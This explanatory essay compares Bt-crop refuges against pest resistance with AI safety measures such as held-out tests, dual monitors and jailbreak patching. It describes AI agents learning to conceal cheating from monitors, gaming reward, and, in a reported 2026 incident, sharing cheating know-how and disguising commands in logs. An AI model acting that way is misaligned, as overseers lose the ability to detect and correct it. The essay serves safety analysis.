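*Practical resistance* means that insects in the field have become resistant enough to make a Bt crop noticeably less useful. The number of known cases rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020, and *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 35, in 11 species and eight countries. Farmers also planted far more Bt crops over this period, so the count isn't a failure rate. Carrière and Tabashnik cite figures closer to a failure rate, with practical resistance in 19 of 38 cases for Bt corn and 6 of 31 for Bt cotton.

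The cotton bollworm in northern China shows how well a large refuge can hold back resistance. In *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023) tracked a mutation that makes the insect resistant with only one copy. Its frequency rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016. Because the mutation was dominant and no longer rare, standard theory predicted that it would quickly take over, but its frequency was still 10% in 2020.

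This is probably because farmers had switched from Bt cotton to corn and other plants that bollworms eat and that contain no Bt toxin, which act as natural refuges. Weighted by how many bollworms each crop supports, refuges averaged 66% of the insect's habitat from 2007 to 2015 and 85% from 2016 to 2019. In Guan and colleagues' simulations, the mutation's frequency would have passed 75% by 2007 if refuges had no effect. With all the natural refuges included, the model predicted 13% in 2020, close to the observed frequency. The team also checked whether changes in insecticide spraying could explain the halt, but spraying had changed in the wrong direction to do so.

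Nobody had planned this refuge. Farmers planted less cotton because labour had become expensive and cotton prices had fallen. Planting less cotton also led to more moths, more damage to other crops and more spraying. Four years without a rise in resistance don't prove that it has stopped rising for good, and Guan and colleagues recommend moving to cotton with several toxins before resistance becomes a serious problem.

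The pink bollworm, another cotton pest, evolved resistance where farmers planted Bt cotton without refuges. India approved Bt cotton in 2002 and required refuges, but only approved seed came with refuge seed. Unapproved seed was already on sale and remained common for years, and researchers found resistance in 2009. China didn't require refuges, but from 2009 many farmers there saved money by planting second-generation seed from Bt hybrids. A quarter of this seed grows into plants without the toxin, so the farmers had accidentally mixed refuges into their fields, and resistance declined.

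*Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019), which describes both cases, treats insects' susceptibility as a common resource, like a fishery. A farmer who plants a refuge suffers the crop damage, while the neighbours share the benefit. American rules require a seed company to stop selling certain Bt seed to a farmer it catches twice in five years without a proper refuge, but the farmer can still buy from a competitor.

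Even a well-run refuge may only delay resistance. In *Type of fitness cost influences the rate of evolution of resistance*, Hackett and Bonsall (2016) conclude from a model that the high-dose/refuge strategy can't preserve susceptibility in the long term unless something else makes resistance nearly impossible. Bt corn controlled the European corn borer for over two decades before researchers found the first resistance, in Nova Scotia in 2018. *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* reports resistance to two more toxins in Canada between 2019 and 2023.

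### Two toxins in one plant

Most Bt corn and cotton now makes two or more toxins against the same pest. If resistance to one toxin is independent of resistance to another, and each is recessive and caused by an allele with a frequency of 0.001, only one insect in a trillion can survive both toxins. Researchers call this *redundant killing*, because each toxin kills the insects that resist the other. Combining drugs works against tuberculosis for the same reason.

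Refuges also work better when a crop has two toxins. Resistance often has a *fitness cost*: resistant insects do worse than others where there is no toxin. On a crop with one toxin, the advantage of resistance usually far outweighs this cost. On a crop with two, an insect that resists only one toxin still dies, so its resistance gives it no benefit there and remains a disadvantage in the refuge.

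Farmers can easily lose this advantage by growing single-toxin crops nearby. Insects there become resistant to the first toxin, so only the second still works against them on the two-toxin crop. Australia avoided this by replacing all its single-toxin cotton with two-toxin cotton within a year, and later moved to three toxins just as quickly. In India, unapproved single-toxin cotton stayed in the fields.

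A normal average doesn't rule out cross-resistance. Wang, Kerns and colleagues bred five strains of corn earworm to resist a newer toxin, Vip3Aa, and tested them on up to five older ones. On average, the strains were about as sensitive to the older toxins as ordinary insects. But individual results ranged from 17 times more sensitive to 65 times more resistant, and one strain was about 15 times more resistant on average. Some of that resistance may already have been present in the fields where the researchers collected the insects.

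In a further, more encouraging experiment, the researchers exposed a strain that resisted three toxins to all three at once. At the higher of two doses, 9 of 64 larvae survived, compared with about 40 expected if the toxins had acted independently. If this also happens in the field, a combination could remain useful after insects have become resistant to each toxin in it.

### Nothing dilutes a jailbreak

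The farming studies don't discuss AI, so any AI equivalent of a refuge is an analogy that needs its own justification. A refuge works because resistant insects mate with susceptible ones and have susceptible offspring. The most literal AI version fails because jailbreaks don't interbreed. If a website lists one jailbreak that works and 50,000 that don't, the one that works is just as effective once an attacker finds it.

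A closer match exists inside training, where different behaviours do compete. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, an evolutionary biologist's analysis of patching, models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that a task is impossible. A monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability *d*_K. Cheating costs the agent *k* in effort, and concealing it costs a further *c*. Successful cheating earns a reward of 1, and a penalty withholds that reward whenever the monitor catches the agent. The two kinds of cheating then pay

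open: 1 − *d*_O − *k*

concealed: 1 − *d*_K − *c* − *k*

so training favours concealment over open cheating whenever *d*_O − *d*_K is greater than *c*.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and *k* and *c* are both 0.05. The table shows the payoffs on a task the agent can't solve honestly.

| What the developer does | Open cheating | Concealed cheating | Giving up |
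|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Withholds the reward when the monitor catches cheating | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fixes the task so that cheating never earns a reward | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |

With no penalty, open cheating earns slightly more reward than concealed cheating, so concealment stays rare. This resembles a refuge where resistance carries a fitness cost, because the detectable variant does better wherever the developer applies no penalty. With the penalty, concealed cheating does better than open cheating. For giving up to become the best option, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating.

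OpenAI already does something like a refuge. Hochberg notes that when the company's misalignment monitors flag a training sample, the sample keeps its reward and stays in training, because penalising it might teach the model to hide its misbehaviour. The drawback is that the model may go on learning to cheat, much as insects go on eating the plants in a refuge.

The table's last row suggests that a developer can often do better than a refuge. Removing the reward for cheating altogether makes honest work the best choice, whether or not the monitor detects cheating. Hochberg's other alternative is to reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, this reward would have to exceed 0.60, and the developer would have to check some of the reports to deter false ones. Neither remedy is complete, because developers mostly repair the flaws that their monitors reveal,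 which can also favour cheating that the monitors miss.

### Tests kept in reserve

Held-out tests and monitors that developers never train against are the more practical candidates for an AI refuge. They preserve the developer's ability to detect faults, though they don't dilute those faults the way a farm refuge dilutes resistance.

Hochberg proposes adding a second monitor with different blind spots and comparing its results with the training monitor's. Suppose an agent cheats openly on 100 tasks and each monitor flags 90 of them. After a patch, the training monitor flags only 30. If the agent now cheats openly on about 33 tasks, the second monitor should also flag about 30. But if the agent still cheats on all 100 and has learned to conceal it, a second monitor that catches 70% of concealed cheating will flag 70. To interpret the comparison, developers would have to establish separately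 how well each monitor detects open and concealed cheating.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that training against a misalignment detector is doomed but that using one to check finished models is a good idea. Suppose half of all training runs produce a trustworthy model, and a detector passes 90% of the trustworthy models and 20% of the others. A developer who discards every model that fails and starts over ends up with a trustworthy one about 82% of the time (0.45 out of 0.55), however many attempts it takes. If the developer instead trains each model until it passes, passing may no longer be evidence that the model is trustworthy, and the chance could fall back to 50%.

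Hochberg's stricter rule is that developers must not use the independent monitor to choose between versions of a model either, because that is also a form of selection. In the same example, 550 of 1,000 models pass, and 100 of these are untrustworthy. The detector is useful, but it can't be used to distinguish those 100 from the other 450. A developer therefore needs at least one test for choosing a model and another for measuring how good the choice was.

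A test held back from training can't improve the model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to that post, argues that developers have many imperfect measures of alignment and should train on some while holding others in reserve. This seems right, and it can also apply to individual failures. Suppose a red team finds 100 failures and the developer sets 20 aside at random. Training on the other 80 might fix 76 of them and 12 of the 20. The 60% success rate on the failures set aside estimates how far the fixes generalise. In the earlier counting example, how far fixes generalised largely determined whether faults built up.

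The developer can then patch the remaining eight, so users aren't exposed to a known failure for long. But this uses up the reserve, so the next round needs new failures. All 20 are also failures that the red team could find. Refuge insects belong to the same population as those on the crop, whereas a model's undiscovered faults may differ systematically from its known ones.

Reserves can run down in another way. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* suggests that selection pressure may be a finite resource. If developers select too hard on a fixed set of measures, models may drift in ways that those measures don't detect. A public safety test is also a common resource, because any company that trains on it improves its own score but makes the test less useful to everyone who relies on it. Farmers can reliably notice when pests lose susceptibility, because an insect can't pretend to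 be susceptible. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, antibiotic resistance, and relevant lessons for the mitigation of risk*, similarly found that feedback was more reliable for antibiotics than for AI.

### Leaving minor flaws unpatched

A developer could also copy the refuge more directly by leaving some harmless jailbreaks open. People who only want to show that they can beat the safeguards might then stop there, and the developer would learn from their attempts how attackers work. Some of Claude Fable 5's minor jailbreaks would be candidates, since they worked only on requests that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution.

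Leaving a minor flaw unpatched has clear drawbacks, though. The flaw can be one step in a serious attack, attackers can use it for practice, and the developer might have misjudged its severity. Anyone with a dangerous goal would also ignore a harmless jailbreak and keep looking, so it would mostly distract the people who pose the least threat.

A weak safeguard also makes a poor refuge, because a refuge contains no toxin. A filter that stops clumsy attempts but lets slightly better ones through is more like a crop with too low a dose of toxin, which farmers try hard to avoid because it kills ordinary insects and spares those carrying resistance genes.

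### Lessons from bacteria for groups of agents

The economist Sylvain Chassang draws a similar lesson from antibiotics. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), he asks whether good behaviour can survive in a population of AI agents that copy, trade with and learn from one another.

The experiment simulates 100 farms over 100 rounds. An AI model runs each farm according to a short written list of principles, which it revises after every round. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and they have to trade to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Farms that invest more are more likely to gain new farms, which inherit their principles. Giving beer to humans therefore slows the spread of the principle that requires it.

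All the farms began with a rule to give humans at least half their beer. Farms with little else in their principles gave 14% over the whole run. Those that also refused to trade with farms that didn't commit to sharing gave 22%, and those that also required their partners to be selective gave 27%. The farms that gave the most, 33%, relaxed their demands when sharing became rare. Sharing still declined over time in every version.

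Chassang's mathematical model helps explain the decline. Suppose *N* farms are either selfish or strict enforcers who give away a share *s* of their beer, and farms very occasionally switch type at random. In the long run, the average share of enforcers is

(1 − *s*)^(*N*−1) / (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N*−1))

This is about 0.2% when ten farms give away half their beer. Strict enforcers can shut out a single selfish farm, but if several appear together, the enforcers' generosity makes it hard for the enforcers to recover. The simulation's pace isn't a forecast, since Chassang chose high rates of replacement and random change to reduce the computing needed.

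Chassang suggests several lessons from antibiotic resistance:

- Weak exposure is dangerous. Doses too low to stop ordinary bacteria still favour resistant ones, and an agent that repeatedly meets weak safeguards can learn to get around them. Laboratories with poor security therefore create a risk for everyone else.
- Resistance spreads sideways. Bacteria pass one another small rings of DNA called *plasmids*, and agents can pass on know-how through files, prompts and code.
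- Stress tests need oversight. Biologists sometimes breed resistant microbes to learn how resistance evolves, under safety rules that depend on the danger. Chassang wants similar rules for experiments that train AI systems to get around safeguards, based on what the training might produce as well as on the starting model.
- Some capability should stay in reserve. The World Health Organization restricts certain antibiotics to cases where others are inadequate. Developers could likewise keep the models they use for monitoring ahead of those they release widely, so that other agents have no chance to adapt to them.

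The last of these is a closer analogy for held-out tests than the refuge is. Doctors keep a reserve antibiotic effective by seldom using it, much as developers keep a held-out test informative by never training on it. The lesson about weak exposure is harder to apply to red-teaming, because red-teaming has to expose safeguards to attack to improve them. The lesson is still a reason to red-team in private, where the attacker's know-how can't spread.

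### Where the comparison breaks down

The case for refuges depends on how insects inherit resistance. Each parent passes on half its genes, so a resistant insect's offspring can be susceptible. People, by contrast, copy jailbreaks whole and can combine the best parts of several. Faults inside a model can carry over to a new version, which usually starts from the old one's weights, but as Hochberg points out, a model has no genes and doesn't reproduce. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they help the insect, whereas training changes a model in whatever direction earns more reward. A penalty can therefore create a new way of evading the monitor as well as favour an existing one. Resistance could develop faster in a model than in insects as a result, but a developer, unlike a farmer, can also train directly towards the desired trait, in this case honesty.

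Fitness costs give farmers only limited help against resistance. Carrière and Tabashnik found that these costs averaged 14% where practical resistance had evolved and 30% where it hadn't, but the difference was borderline even after they excluded one species with doubtful data. In their simulations, fitness costs had little effect unless refuges were very large. An unused jailbreak has no equivalent cost, though concealed cheating might have one if hiding takes effort that the model could spend on the task. That cost may be small, and hiding may be easier for a more capable model.

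Another difference is that AI agents can plan ahead and insects can't. Chassang gives this as a limit of the comparison with bacteria and suggests insurgents as a better model. Insurgents depend on hiding in a larger population, so other agents could be trained to recognise misconduct, keep evidence and report it. According to Hochberg, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrongly expected the scorer to audit their records, and they disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the records that investigators examined, although OpenAI found no effect on the logs its own monitors use. Agents that anticipate detection in this way can adapt before any earlier generation has been caught, so a refuge offers no protection against them.

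Know-how also spreads much faster than genes. The bollworm mutation took ten years to go from 0.1% to 10%. In the Hugging Face incident, a new agent found the shared message board about ten hours after another agent had set it up. The new agent received a file of research on how to cheat, accepted the first agent's mistaken idea of how the scorer worked, and was soon directing hundreds of others. Chassang notes that the agents spread ideas and don't seem to have copied themselves. The closest equivalent to slowing the spread of resistance would be to keep agents from exchanging messages and files unless their task requires it.

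The only clear advantage AI developers have over farmers is that they can replace their defenses faster. Hackett and Bonsall cite an estimate that a new pesticide takes more than a decade to develop and launch, and thousands or millions of farmers then have to use it properly. Farmers protect the current toxin because there may be no replacement. A company that runs its own model can change a filter for every user within a day, so it has much less reason to tolerate a known jailbreak to keep the filter effective. Models with publicly downloadable weights are more like seed that farmers already have, because the developer can't recall them. Even a company that can replace a filter quickly may have no quick replacement for a test that its models have learned to pass.
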